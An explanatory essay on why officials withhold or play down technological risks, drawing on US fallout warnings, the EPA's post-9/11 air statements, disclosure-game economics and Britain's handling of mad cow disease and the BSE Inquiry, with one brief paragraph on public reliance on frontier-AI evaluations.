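# Official silence about technological risk, its consequences, and the case of frontier AI

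## What is official silence about a technological risk?

Official silence about a technological risk occurs when a public body withholds, delays or plays down what it knows about a danger from a technology or an industry. In the spring of 1953, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, was testing bombs in the Nevada desert. Radioactive fallout fogs film, so for several days after each explosion AEC staff spoke daily with the film manufacturers' trade association, including at weekends, and passed on forecasts of where the fallout would come down. *Cooperation With the Photographic Industry* (Eisenbud, 1954), a memorandum to AEC headquarters from the head of its health and safety laboratory in New York, describes these contacts and passes on the industry's complaint that the service had since got worse. The AEC gave no comparable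 forecasts to dairy farmers or to parents. At a 1997 hearing, Senator Tom Harkin asked where the maps for farmers and parents were (U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60*, 1998).

Disclosure is the opposite of official silence. It means that officials tell the public what they know about a risk and how uncertain they are. Discovery is when the public learns that officials knew more than they had said. Discovery of the film warnings came in 1997, when people who had been children in 1953 were middle-aged.

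Official silence about a technological risk is possible because most people can't measure the risk themselves. Few can measure the radioactive iodine in their own milk, for example, so they have to trust what an official body says without checking it. The public now depends on others in the same way for information about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies and government institutes evaluate these models with structured tests of what they can do and how well their safeguards hold, and everyone else sees only the results that someone chose to publish.

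### Five forms

Holding back a finished report is the most obvious way to keep quiet, but officials have at least four others.

- Not testing. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), in *Let Them Drink Milk*, an article from a watchdog group on nuclear weapons, describe how the Public Health Service sampled milk near the Nevada test site in 1953: it took a carton from a shop, although most people in the area drank milk from their own cows.
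- Not publishing. By the account in High Country News' *A cover-up over fallout?*, the US National Cancer Institute completed a study of fallout in 1992 and made the findings public only in 1997. The institute's explanation was that the report had not been ready.
- Reassuring. A reassurance is an official statement that something is safe which leaves out known grounds for doubt. A week after the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, the EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, called the air around the ruins safe. Its own inspector general later found that it had lacked the data to say so.
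- Narrowing the words or thresholds that define danger. Asbestos samples from the same ruins came out at two to three times the EPA's danger limit, and White House edits described them as "slightly above" it, as the Center for Public Integrity reported.
- Restricting who may speak. The day after the attack, the head of the EPA told staff to clear all statements to the media with the National Security Council first, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *World Trade Center Rescue Workers Believed EPA, Ended Up Sick*.

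The forms of official silence work together. From 12 September, the EPA's statements had to pass through the White House, so officials there could change the wording. In its draft release for 16 September, the agency warned that the air near the site could contain more asbestos than the safe level. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA’s 9/11 Air Ratings Distorted, Report Says* describes how a White House environmental council persuaded the agency to cut cautions from its releases and add reassurance. On 18 September, the EPA announced that the air was safe.

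Officials can change thresholds as well as wording. In 1962, after radioactive iodine in Utah milk exceeded the federal guideline, the Federal Radiation Council announced that its guidelines should not apply to fallout without further study. The council said this was because any extra disease would be too rare to detect and countermeasures might do more harm than good.

Not testing differs from the other forms of silence because a body cannot withhold a measurement it never took. It counts as official silence only if officials already had reason to test and avoided doing so. The shop-bought carton in Utah may be an example of this or of carelessness.

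### What does not count

At the 1997 hearing, Senator Harry Reid of Nevada gave a kinder account of the tests than Harkin did. Reid wrote that well-meaning scientists and politicians had assured themselves as well as the public that the risk was negligible, and that its scale became evident only much later. If so, they could not have withheld the scale of the risk, because they did not know it. Which senator is right probably depends on the year, and Reid's account fits 1951 much better than 1957. Ortmeyer and Makhijani point to researchers at Hanford, a government nuclear site, who concluded in 1953 that radioactive iodine would turn up in dairy products. Scientific papers gave further warnings about milk in 1954 and 1955.

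In a scientific disagreement, officials have evidence and honestly dispute what it means. In 1962, a branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that children in one Utah town might have received high radiation doses to the thyroid, and a review committee attached a warning to treat the conclusions with caution. Publishing an estimate along with the doubts about it is disclosure. But according to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, the AEC had first tried to suppress the report. Doubts about a finding are a poor reason for withholding it entirely.

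Officials can keep quiet about a risk without lying, since a lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), on mad cow disease in Britain, cleared officials of concealing growing scientific knowledge but found that nobody had told the public when the perceived likelihood of a risk to humans changed.

Dangerous detail is information that would help someone cause the harm, rather than information that the harm is possible. The AEC's bomb designs contained plenty of it, but a forecast that rain would bring fallout down on pasture in Iowa did not. The AEC may have had other reasons for keeping its test schedule secret.

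### Three tests for a strategic silence

Public bodies also stay silent because they are disorganized. A silence can be called strategic only if officials had the information, chose not to share it, and stated their motive in a document or statement of their own. If they had the information but never made a choice, "neglect" is the better word, because a result can sit in one office without reaching the person who writes the press releases. If they left no record of their motive, the silence may be real, but people will be tempted to infer its purpose from its consequences.

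The film warnings meet part of this standard. Eisenbud's memorandum is good evidence that the AEC had forecasts of where fallout would land, but not that the staff thought those amounts were dangerous to people. A level of radioactivity that spoils film need not hurt anyone. The evidence that the AEC chose whom to tell is stronger. Its military division approved what information could be shared. Secret and confidential material then went to a committee of industry experts with security clearance, and less sensitive material went to the trade association's secretary. At least the unclassified material could have gone to farmers too.

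The evidence is weakest on motive. *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997) quotes Senator Harkin, who four decades later could only "surmise" that officials had wanted to avoid a public reaction against the tests. Documenting the motive would require other records.

The World Trade Center statements come closer to passing. The asbestos samples existed, the inspector general documented the edits, and the Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports* records that President Bush's senior environmental adviser said national security justified the White House's involvement. The adviser gave this reason two years later, under criticism, so it may not have been the real reason at the time. The word "safe" needs separate treatment because the EPA lacked adequate data on some pollutants. For those, it had no bad results to withhold, but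 it did not disclose that the data were missing.

### How cases come to light

Wald reported that the government declassified the archived papers on the film warnings in the 1980s, that Hazel O'Leary, a former energy secretary, made them public as part of an openness initiative, and that the watchdog group then pieced the story together. Part of the story had been in print since January 1957, in a semiannual report published by the AEC itself and cited by Ortmeyer and Makhijani. Even when papers are in a public file or a library, the information in them remains undiscovered until somebody reads them and recognizes its significance.

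Archives are the best evidence of what officials knew on a given date. They are weaker evidence of decisions to say nothing, which people seldom write down. The agency also usually controls what it declassifies, and by the time the files open, the witnesses are often no longer available. A Kodak spokesman told Wald that nobody still at the company knew whether the government had warned it. The trade association executive who confirmed the warnings had joined in 1967, years after the tests.

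Lawsuits can bring documents out sooner. But courts settle liability and claimants mostly want compensation, so the questions are limited to those that bear on the claim. Williams (2026), in *Public inquiries*, a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, judges civil actions poor at finding the root of systemic failures, though a group claim against the Post Office eventually forced the British government to open an inquiry. A threat to sue can also end in a private arrangement. According to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, Kodak got its fallout warnings after threatening to sue the AEC, and the public learned nothing from the dispute.

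Leaks can provide evidence even sooner. A genuine leaked memo proves that someone knew something on a certain day. But the leaker chooses what to release, and a single page rarely shows who else read it or how they replied.

Measurements made abroad are the hardest evidence for a government to control. Kodak, a company in New York State, traced fogged film to Russian nuclear tests as well as American ones. Such measurements are strong proof that radioactive material escaped and travelled, but they do not show what officials knew or why they kept quiet.

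The fullest accounts come from public inquiries, which a government sets up but does not run. A serving or retired judge most often leads them. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) counted 63 launched in the UK in the 20 years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous 20 years. It found that people often seek an inquiry as a last resort, after earlier investigations have failed and sometimes after public bodies have obstructed them. A statutory inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, so it is good at working out who knew what and when, but it can be very slow. The British inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, and much of the delay came from a dispute with the Metropolitan Police over what information to disclose.

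Williams explains that under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, who chairs it and what it may examine, and that the inquiry cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 studies, adds that ministers can restrict access to evidence and that narrow terms of reference can exclude awkward subjects.

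Williams thinks an inquiry's final report is better treated as what the chair believes the facts to be than as plain fact, which is how readers tend to take it. Chairs often have to say what standard of proof they are using, and some separate what they are certain of from what they think fairly likely. Some of the studies in the review by Goodwin and colleagues criticise inquiries for pressing a messy series of events into one coherent story. The choice of where to start and stop the chronology can suggest that officials should have seen the disaster coming. Legal methods also suit a discrete event better than a failure spread across an institution. The review includes a counterexample, the American report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which avoided naming individual culprits. So an inquiry's finding that a letter reached a minister on a certain day deserves a lot of weight, but its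 explanation of why the minister did nothing deserves less.

### The cases nobody sees

All these kinds of evidence depend on someone having investigated, and people mostly investigate after harm. Goodwin and colleagues describe inquiries as a response to deaths, serious injuries and flagrant abuses. One study in their review suggests that whether an inquiry is held depends on how relatable the victims are, how visible the failings are and how blameworthy the behaviour is. Silence about a danger that never caused harm has no victims, so it is unlikely to lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit, and historians probably won't study it either.

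Silences that were never exposed are also missing from the record. Williams notes that the ministers most closely associated with an alleged wrong usually hold the power to call an inquiry, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether ministers refused one to protect themselves. Often only a later inquiry reveals the resistance, as happened with the Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how British patients were given blood products infected with HIV and hepatitis.

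Studying only the silences that came to light can be very misleading. Suppose officials kept quiet about 100 risks, 10 of which turned out to be serious, and only five of those 10 silences came to light. A historian would find five cases, all disasters, and might conclude that silence always ends badly, although 90 of the 100 silences concerned dangers that never materialised. The historian would also miss the five disasters in which the silence was never discovered. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. Known cases are therefore decent evidence of how officials keep quiet and how people react when they find out, but they cannot be used to estimate how often silence is discovered or how often the danger is real.

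## Why would a government keep quiet about a risk it knows of?

A government may keep quiet about a risk to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. In an April 1947 memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission asked colleagues to classify as secret, and not release, any document on experiments with humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials maintained for decades that this kind of secrecy served only national security, until a presidential committee released the memo. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported on it after the release.

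The wartime bomb project injected people with plutonium, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited the records when it took over in January 1947. According to the Department of Energy's *The AEC's Reaction*, the commission kept the injections secret because of concerns about public relations and legal liability, and evidently not for reasons directly related to national security. It also issued requirements for future research on human subjects, so its leaders apparently saw something wrong with the old practice while they were hiding it.

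### What officials stand to lose

Haywood's memo covers liability and bad publicity. Governments have other reasons to keep quiet, and several usually operate at once.

One reason is to protect an industry or its exports. A warning reduces sales immediately, and foreign governments can close their borders to a product within days. The farmers and workers who lose money know who caused the loss. People who avoid an illness because of a warning never find out that it protected them, so they don't thank anyone.

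Officials may also expect panic, meaning flight or hoarding that makes matters worse. They can fear this even when they think the risk is small. The Independent quotes the BSE Inquiry's judgement that officials who thought beef was probably harmless "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". Officials can also say "panic" when they mean lost sales, because it sounds more respectable, so it matters which they had in mind.

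Officials may also keep quiet to protect a military programme. Deseret News lists the fear of having tests halted among the reasons for Cold War secrecy. A government that depends on another country for weapons or intelligence may stay silent if an admission would embarrass that country or make it less willing to share. Some military secrecy is justified, and outsiders can't inspect a secret to see whether it was worth keeping, so national security is a convenient explanation for silences that have other causes.

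Liability, unlike the other motives, tends to grow. Claimants can use an admission as evidence in court, and every year of silence may add people with a claim.

Officials' own earlier errors also give them a reason to keep quiet. An official who discloses a risk after reassuring the public has to explain the reassurance as well as the risk. *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) examines how Israel's banking regulator responded to public criticism between 1996 and 2012. Some kinds of allegation made the regulator more willing to acknowledge a problem, but it then mostly blamed others. The study covers one agency in one country and concerns banking rather than physical danger, but it suggests that even an agency that admits a problem will try to protect its own record.

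### One body with two jobs

A promoter-regulator conflict, in which one body must both promote an industry and police it, strengthens most of these motives. A separate safety regulator loses little when sales fall, and the public will blame it if people get hurt. A body that also promotes the industry counts falling sales as its own failure. If it approved the product or encouraged investment in it, issuing a warning also means admitting a mistake. It usually holds the data too, so nobody else is in a good position to contradict it. The AEC, for instance, ran the bomb tests and also decided who received the fallout forecasts.

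The conflict does not prove that a body favoured the industry. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which handled mad cow disease, was responsible for both farming and much of food safety, but the BSE Inquiry found that it did not have a policy of leaning towards producers at consumers' expense. A ministry could lean that way without having a policy, for example in choosing which doubts to follow up, but anyone who alleges this needs more evidence than the fact that it had both responsibilities.

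### Why silence should not work

Economists have argued that strategic silence is self-defeating. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

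The same reasoning applies to a risk. Suppose a government laboratory grades a food's danger from 1 (slight) to 5 (severe), and each grade is equally likely. Officials want the public to think the danger is as low as possible. They can publish the true grade or say nothing, and the public knows that they have a result. If officials stayed silent whatever the grade, the public's best guess would be the average, 3. Officials with a 1 or a 2 would then do better by publishing, so the public would take silence to mean a grade of 3 or higher.

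| Grades still silent | Public's best guess on hearing nothing | Who now does better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

Only officials with a 5 are left, and silence gains them nothing because the public already assumes the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result in what he called persuasion games, where an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what to show a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. In his model, the decision-maker's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is to disclose everything.

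This argument depends on assumptions that real governments and audiences often fail to meet. If it described governments well, official silence would hardly exist or would fool nobody.

Grossman assumed that buyers could check every statement afterwards at no cost. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Official statements that something is "safe" are closer to the doctor's claim.

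Disclosure also had no drawbacks in these models, whereas it has considerable ones for officials. In the standard theory, such a drawback is enough to keep some bad news hidden. That result now looks less certain, because *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) found that if investors read company reports imprecisely, firms may disclose everything even when disclosure has a small cost. A firm with mediocre news can hope that investors will mistake it for a better firm. The model concerns firms and share prices, and nobody seems to have shown that it holds for ministries.

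Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. By the same logic, a ministry with readings from ten monitoring stations and room for three in a press release would choose the three lowest. A sceptical reader can assume that the other seven were at least as high as the highest of those three, but cannot tell how much higher.

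### Silence from people who know nothing

Milgrom himself pointed out another weakness in his proof, which requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, an official may be silent because they have no information to report.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would not help their competitors. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information. As Dye (2015) later explained in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a seller with bad news can then hide among the sellers who have received no news. The sellers with no news cannot credibly prove that they know nothing.

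In the food example, suppose now that there is only a 50% chance that the laboratory has run the test, and that the public knows this. Officials with grades 1 to 3 still publish. Officials with a 4 or a 5 stay silent, and so do officials with no result. When the public hears nothing, it averages over these possibilities and guesses a grade of about 3.4. Officials with a 4 or a 5 are better off with that guess than with the truth, so the unravelling stops. If the public instead thinks there is a 90% chance that the test took place, its best guess rises to about 4.3, and only officials with a 5 still gain by staying silent.

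The public can interpret official silence correctly only if it has some idea of what officials have measured. Dairy farmers in 1953 could learn nothing from the absence of a fallout forecast if they didn't know the Atomic Energy Commission was making forecasts.

An agency may also be silent because it is confident. Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, studied an overlapping period at the same Israeli banking regulator and found that it tended not to respond to public comment on issues where it generally had a strong reputation. Its silence was therefore not always an admission of a problem.

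### An experiment on silence

Even when the audience knows that someone has the information, it may not be suspicious enough of their silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The researchers also asked players what they believed, including what senders expected receivers to do.

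By Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning, nearly all senders should have disclosed. Instead, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' expectations were accurate on average, so senders were not making a mistake by withholding.

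An experimental game is very different from government, and the players had less at stake than officials or the public do. But the need for feedback probably makes the problem worse outside the laboratory. A player can find out within minutes what was withheld, while the families who drank Utah milk in the 1950s waited about four decades, far too long for the experience to teach them how to interpret the next silence.

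The law can encourage people to trust silence. *No news is good news* (2016) presents a model in which managers face lawsuits for hiding bad news. Investors come to treat silence as a good sign because they assume the company would have reported anything bad. A public body with a reputation for honesty may benefit from a similar assumption, so its silence could mislead more people than the silence of a body that nobody believes.

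### When silence pays the official

If silence can work, an official has to weigh it against the danger of discovery. A simple rule captures the main considerations. Silence pays the official when

immediate cost of disclosure > chance of discovery × later penalty × weight the official gives the future.

Disclosing a risk can lead to lost sales, lawsuits and angry colleagues, while the penalty for being found to have hidden it includes a ruined career and the loss of public trust. An official who cares about a penalty years away as much as about one today gives it a weight of 1, and an official who expects to have left office by then gives it a lower weight.

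Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing a risk would do an official 100 units of harm, while staying silent carries a 0.5 chance of discovery and a penalty of 400 units if discovered. If the official gives future harm 0.4 times the weight of present harm, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 400 × 0.4 = 80 units, which is less than 100, so the official does better by staying silent. If the official weighs future and present harm equally, the expected penalty is 200 units and disclosure is the better choice. The two options are equally bad for the official at a weight of 0.5.

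The rule also shows how promoting an industry can change a regulator's behaviour. Suppose that 70 of the 100 is damage to the industry. A separate safety regulator that counts only the remaining 30 would disclose even at a weight of 0.4, since 30 is less than 80. At the same weight, a body that also promotes the industry counts the full 100 and keeps quiet. Earlier reassurances also encourage silence. If having to retract one adds 150, the total rises to 250, and even an official who gives the future full weight has a reason to stay silent.

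Contrary to this rule, a higher penalty or a better chance of discovery can make sellers in a market disclose less often. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) shows this in a model where a seller caught hiding an unfavourable estimate must pay damages to buyers. Suppose the seller hides an estimate and gets 100 for something that informed buyers would value at 60. With a 50% chance of having to pay damages equal to the overcharge of 40, the seller expects to lose 20 and still comes out 20 ahead. Buyers who expect compensation will also pay more for an asset that comes with no information, which makes hiding more profitable. An official who loses a job pays nothing to the people who were misled, so the result probably doesn't carry over in full. But a penalty still won't deter an official from keeping quiet if its expected size is smaller than the gain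 from silence.

Officials can also avoid a disclosure rule by not investigating a risk. Dahm, González and Porteiro modelled an agency that spends resources on detecting whether firms have withheld information, and fines those that have. In the model, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also discouraged firms from searching for information. A ministry that fears being caught withholding information could respond in the same way.

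### The people who were not warned

So far, the rule counts only the consequences for the official. Suppose a warning would also spare the public illness valued at 300. If the official stays silent, people who had no say in the decision suffer that illness, whether or not anyone discovers the silence.

When harm to the public is included, disclosure is clearly better even if the chance of discovery is zero, because it costs 100 and prevents 300. The official with a weight of 0.4 still gains by keeping quiet, but only by 20, since silence costs that official 80 and disclosure costs 100. Counting the public's harm at about 7% of its real size would be enough to change that official's mind. On these numbers, an official who understood the danger and stayed silent would have to be almost completely indifferent to it. Some may have been, but most officials probably care more than that about whether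 people get ill.

Sincere doubt explains such a silence more easily. Suppose the officials believe there is only a one in 20 chance that the danger is real, and that they will face a penalty only if it is. The expected harm falls from 300 to 15 and the expected penalty from 80 to 4. Silence then has a total expected loss of 19, compared with 100 for disclosure, even if the officials give full weight to the public's illness. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if they put the chance above about one in four.

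The BSE Inquiry explained that the British government reassured the public about beef because it believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. That belief excuses much of the government's conduct, but it doesn't settle whether officials should have withheld the odds. The public might have decided differently about a one in 20 chance, particularly if people could avoid it by eating something else.

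### Beliefs that suit the believer

The rule takes the officials' estimate of the danger as given, but officials who want a risk to be remote may come to believe that it is. They then get the answer they wanted from the calculation without being knowingly dishonest. According to Just Food, the agriculture minister Nick Brown told Parliament that the BSE report had found that many of those dealing with the disease "hoped and believed" that nobody would ever find a link to humans. He added that the official line had allowed no other view, and that dissenting scientists tended to be derided.

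Self-deception is hard to tell apart from an honest mistake, because both leave documents in which officials say the risk is small. How officials treat dissent is better evidence, because those who are unsure have a reason to listen to a scientist who disagrees, while those who need the risk to be small have a reason not to. Self-deception also matters for policy, because heavier penalties might deter officials who deliberately hide a risk but will do little to deter those who sincerely see no danger.

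### When nobody decides

The rule also assumes that one person has the result, weighs the consequences and chooses. In a large department, three different people may do these things. In a Commons debate on the BSE report (Hansard, 2001), a speaker cited the inquiry's finding that poor communication between departments had delayed necessary action. The BSE Inquiry also found that the government sometimes waited for advice from outside experts when it could have decided faster without it. Delays like these can keep a warning from the public for months without anyone deciding to withhold it.

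An order to keep something secret can hide more than its author intended. In May 1947, a month after receiving Haywood's memo, H. A. Fidler noted that the AEC's declassification staff were reading the term "human experiment" very strictly. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* recounts that they were applying it to routine checks on plant workers who might have been exposed to too much radiation. Another colonel had told Fidler that only experiments in which someone deliberately put material into a human body needed to be secret.

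## What happened when Britain reassured the public about mad cow disease?

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is fatal and leaves the brains of cattle full of microscopic holes. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. Cooking does not destroy it. British cattle caught BSE from feed containing meat and bone meal, a powder made from slaughterhouse waste, including the remains of infected cattle. People who ate infected tissue could develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal.

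Cattle usually show no symptoms for about five years after infection, and people probably show none for a decade or more. Officials therefore had to decide what to tell the public long before anyone could know whether beef was dangerous.

### The first months

In November 1986, pathologists at the agriculture ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised BSE as a new disease. It looked like scrapie, a brain disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without known harm to the people who ate them. In December, the laboratory's head of pathology, Raymond Bradley, warned colleagues in a note that scrapie in cattle would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for people. He said he had marked the note confidential for these reasons.

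During the first half of 1987, the laboratory restricted what its staff could tell outsiders. The BSE inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, later concluded that the laboratory should not have done so. The ministry needed reports from vets to find out how far the disease had spread, but vets who had never heard of it were unlikely to report it. The first scientific description appeared in the *Veterinary Record* at the end of October 1987.

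This restriction comes closest of anything in the BSE case to passing the three tests for a strategic silence, because Bradley's note records a motive. But officials withheld news of a small number of sick cattle, when nobody yet had evidence that the disease could infect people.

### A "remote" risk

By the end of 1987, the ministry's epidemiologist had traced the disease to meat and bone meal. According to the Commons debate in Hansard (2001), ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health but did not tell the public. In April 1988, the government appointed a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the implications for animals and people.

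Without waiting for its recommendations, the agriculture minister banned farmers from feeding protein from cattle and sheep back to those animals, starting on 18 July 1988. The ministry gave the feed trade about five weeks to clear its stocks, but some farmers and merchants kept using them for longer.

Southwood later said at the inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the ministry's most senior official, had told him he hoped the working party's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews replied that no record supported this, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). The conversation had taken place a decade earlier, so neither man's memory of it is conclusive. Even if Andrews did apply this pressure, the working party still promptly recommended that the government destroy sick cattle, a policy that required compensation for farmers.

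In February 1989, the working party reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong. Its confidence rested largely on the comparison with scrapie, since nobody had observed the new disease for long enough to know what it could do.

On the day of publication, the government relayed to the Lords the conclusion that the risk was remote and listed the action already taken on feed, as Hansard records. Over the following years, ministers and officials often repeated the word "remote" without the warning. A provisional judgement about a disease scientists had known about for barely two years came to sound like an established fact. Farmers Weekly noted that this judgement remained the basis of government policy until March 1996.

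The government did take one precaution that went well beyond the advice of Southwood's working party, which had recommended keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food. In November 1989, ministers banned brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food. This was probably the most important protection the British public got. But ministers said the meat was safe anyway and presented the ban as extra caution, which gave slaughterhouse workers little reason to be careful.

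The government had introduced measures in case BSE could kill people, but the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) particularly criticised it for not telling the public, or those who had to carry out and enforce the measures, of that possibility. Surprise inspections in 1995 found widespread failures in handling the banned organs, including carcasses with pieces of spinal cord still attached. The inquiry also blamed the political desire for deregulation, which it said had made enforcement worse.

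### The cat and the beefburger

In May 1990, the public learned that a Siamese cat in Bristol had died of a spongiform brain disease, the first that vets had seen in a domestic cat. The obvious suspicion was that the cat had caught BSE from its food, although one case could not prove it. Cats had lived alongside scrapie for centuries, apparently without catching it, so BSE might infect species that scrapie could not. That possibility undermined the main reason for calling the risk to people remote.

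Some schools took beef off their menus, and sales fell. On 16 May, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. She refused it, and he took a bite. The government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone, including children, could safely eat British beef.

Officials wanted to prevent alarm, but their claim about beef depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs properly. Burgers were a poor choice for the demonstration because cheap ones could contain mechanically recovered meat. Machines stripped this meat from bones, including the spine, and sometimes nervous tissue came with it. The government did not ban recovering meat from cattle spines until December 1995.

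Nick Brown, Labour's agriculture minister when the inquiry reported, said that ministers had been wrong to go beyond their officials' advice when assuring the public that beef was safe. They should have stressed how much the safety measures mattered. They could have said that the risk looked small but was uncertain, and that slaughterhouses had to remove the listed organs in case it was real. This would have been accurate and might have improved compliance.

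The reassurances continued as more cats fell ill. Paul Tyler, a Liberal Democrat MP who had been asking questions since July 1992, said in the 2001 debate that the inquiry had shown the answers were "misleading and inadequate", though he did not know whether this was intentional. Brown said that officials had sometimes failed to tell scientists fully how well the measures were working, so some scientific advice was based on incomplete facts.

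### 20 March 1996

Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) was known as a rare brain disease that mostly affected people in their sixties. In May 1995, it killed Stephen Churchill, who was 19. Over the following months, the national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh found other young patients with the same unusual pattern of brain damage. As late as December 1995, ministers were saying there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to people. Their claim was defensible if "evidence" meant proof, but many listeners would have taken it to mean that scientists had looked and found no danger.

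On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons about ten cases of a new form of the disease in people under 42. The government's advisers thought exposure to BSE before the 1989 organ ban was the most likely explanation. The BSE Inquiry found that the surveillance unit had identified the link as early as was reasonably possible. The failure was in what officials had told the public over the previous seven years.

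### What the inquiry concluded

The Labour government elected in 1997 announced the BSE Inquiry that December and set it up in January 1998, according to the inquiry's website. The 16-volume report came out in October 2000.

The inquiry criticised officials less than many people expected. It said that most of those responsible for responding to BSE up to March 1996 "emerge with credit", and that the government had taken sensible measures, though some came late or were poorly enforced. It found that the government did not lie, but that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. Lord Phillips said the government's approach to public information aimed at "sedation", and officials can choose a statement mainly to calm people even when they believe it.

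*Statement by the Rt. Hon Nick Brown* (Brown, 2000) quoted the inquiry's warning that readers hoping for "villains or scapegoats" would be disappointed. The inquiry criticised named individuals, but thought that even the misguided ones had done what they believed their jobs required. John Major, the Conservative prime minister in March 1996, called the inquiry's report "impressive and objective" in *Mr Major's Commons Speech on the BSE Enquiry* (2000).

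In a debate in February 2001, Brown summarised the report as a record of "institutional and political failure up to the highest levels". He was describing his political opponents, and his summary was harsher than the inquiry's own. But when a Labour colleague suggested that senior civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress data, Brown replied that the report did not support this. An MP also said that the parents of Victoria Lowther, one of the first people to die of vCJD, wanted to know why nobody was standing trial.

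### The damage

When Brown presented the report in October 2000, 80 people had died. By the time of the debate less than four months later, 86 had died, and the government was offering interim payments of £25,000 to each affected family. The British death toll had reached 178 by 2016, and most of the victims were young.

By the time of the inquiry's report, BSE had also killed or led to the destruction of more than 170,000 sick cattle. The government had millions of apparently healthy ones slaughtered as a precaution. Beef sales fell by about 40% immediately after the March 1996 announcement but later recovered much of the loss. The European Union banned British beef exports worldwide within a week, allowed limited exports from 1999, and lifted the remaining special restrictions in 2006. By 2002, the crisis had cost the Treasury about £3.7 billion net.

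The disease itself caused most of this damage, which would have followed even if officials had been fully candid. Foreign governments would have banned British beef once scientists linked it to a fatal illness, whatever ministers had said in 1990. The main harm from the reassurance was the loss of trust.

That loss of trust is harder to measure. The inquiry called confidence in government statements about risk "a further casualty of BSE", but it based this judgement on witnesses and documents, not a survey. Regular official surveys of trust in food regulation began only in 2000, so they cannot show how much trust the affair destroyed.

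### The Food Standards Agency

Britain's main institutional response was the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, before the inquiry reported. The government moved food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming to a body whose main objective was to protect consumers. The agency's board meets in public, and the agency can publish its advice to ministers. Brown also promised to make public the scientific advice behind his own decisions.

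Some MPs doubted that such promises would last. Robert Maclennan pointed out that Brown would not be minister forever and asked for a legal requirement of openness. David Heath asked why the government had resisted amendments to the Freedom of Information Bill that would have guaranteed a right to see the factual advice given to ministers. Brown replied that scientific advice should be public but that ministers were entitled to consider policy options in private. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets an official hide a doubt by putting it in a policy paper.

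According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, one of the inquiry's recommendations was to be open about any risk, even one that seems unlikely to affect people. The agency soon did this when scientists feared that BSE might have entered the sheep flock, where it could be mistaken for scrapie. It told the public about this theoretical risk and said that it was not advising anyone to stop eating lamb. Ministers had played down this kind of uncertainty in 1990.

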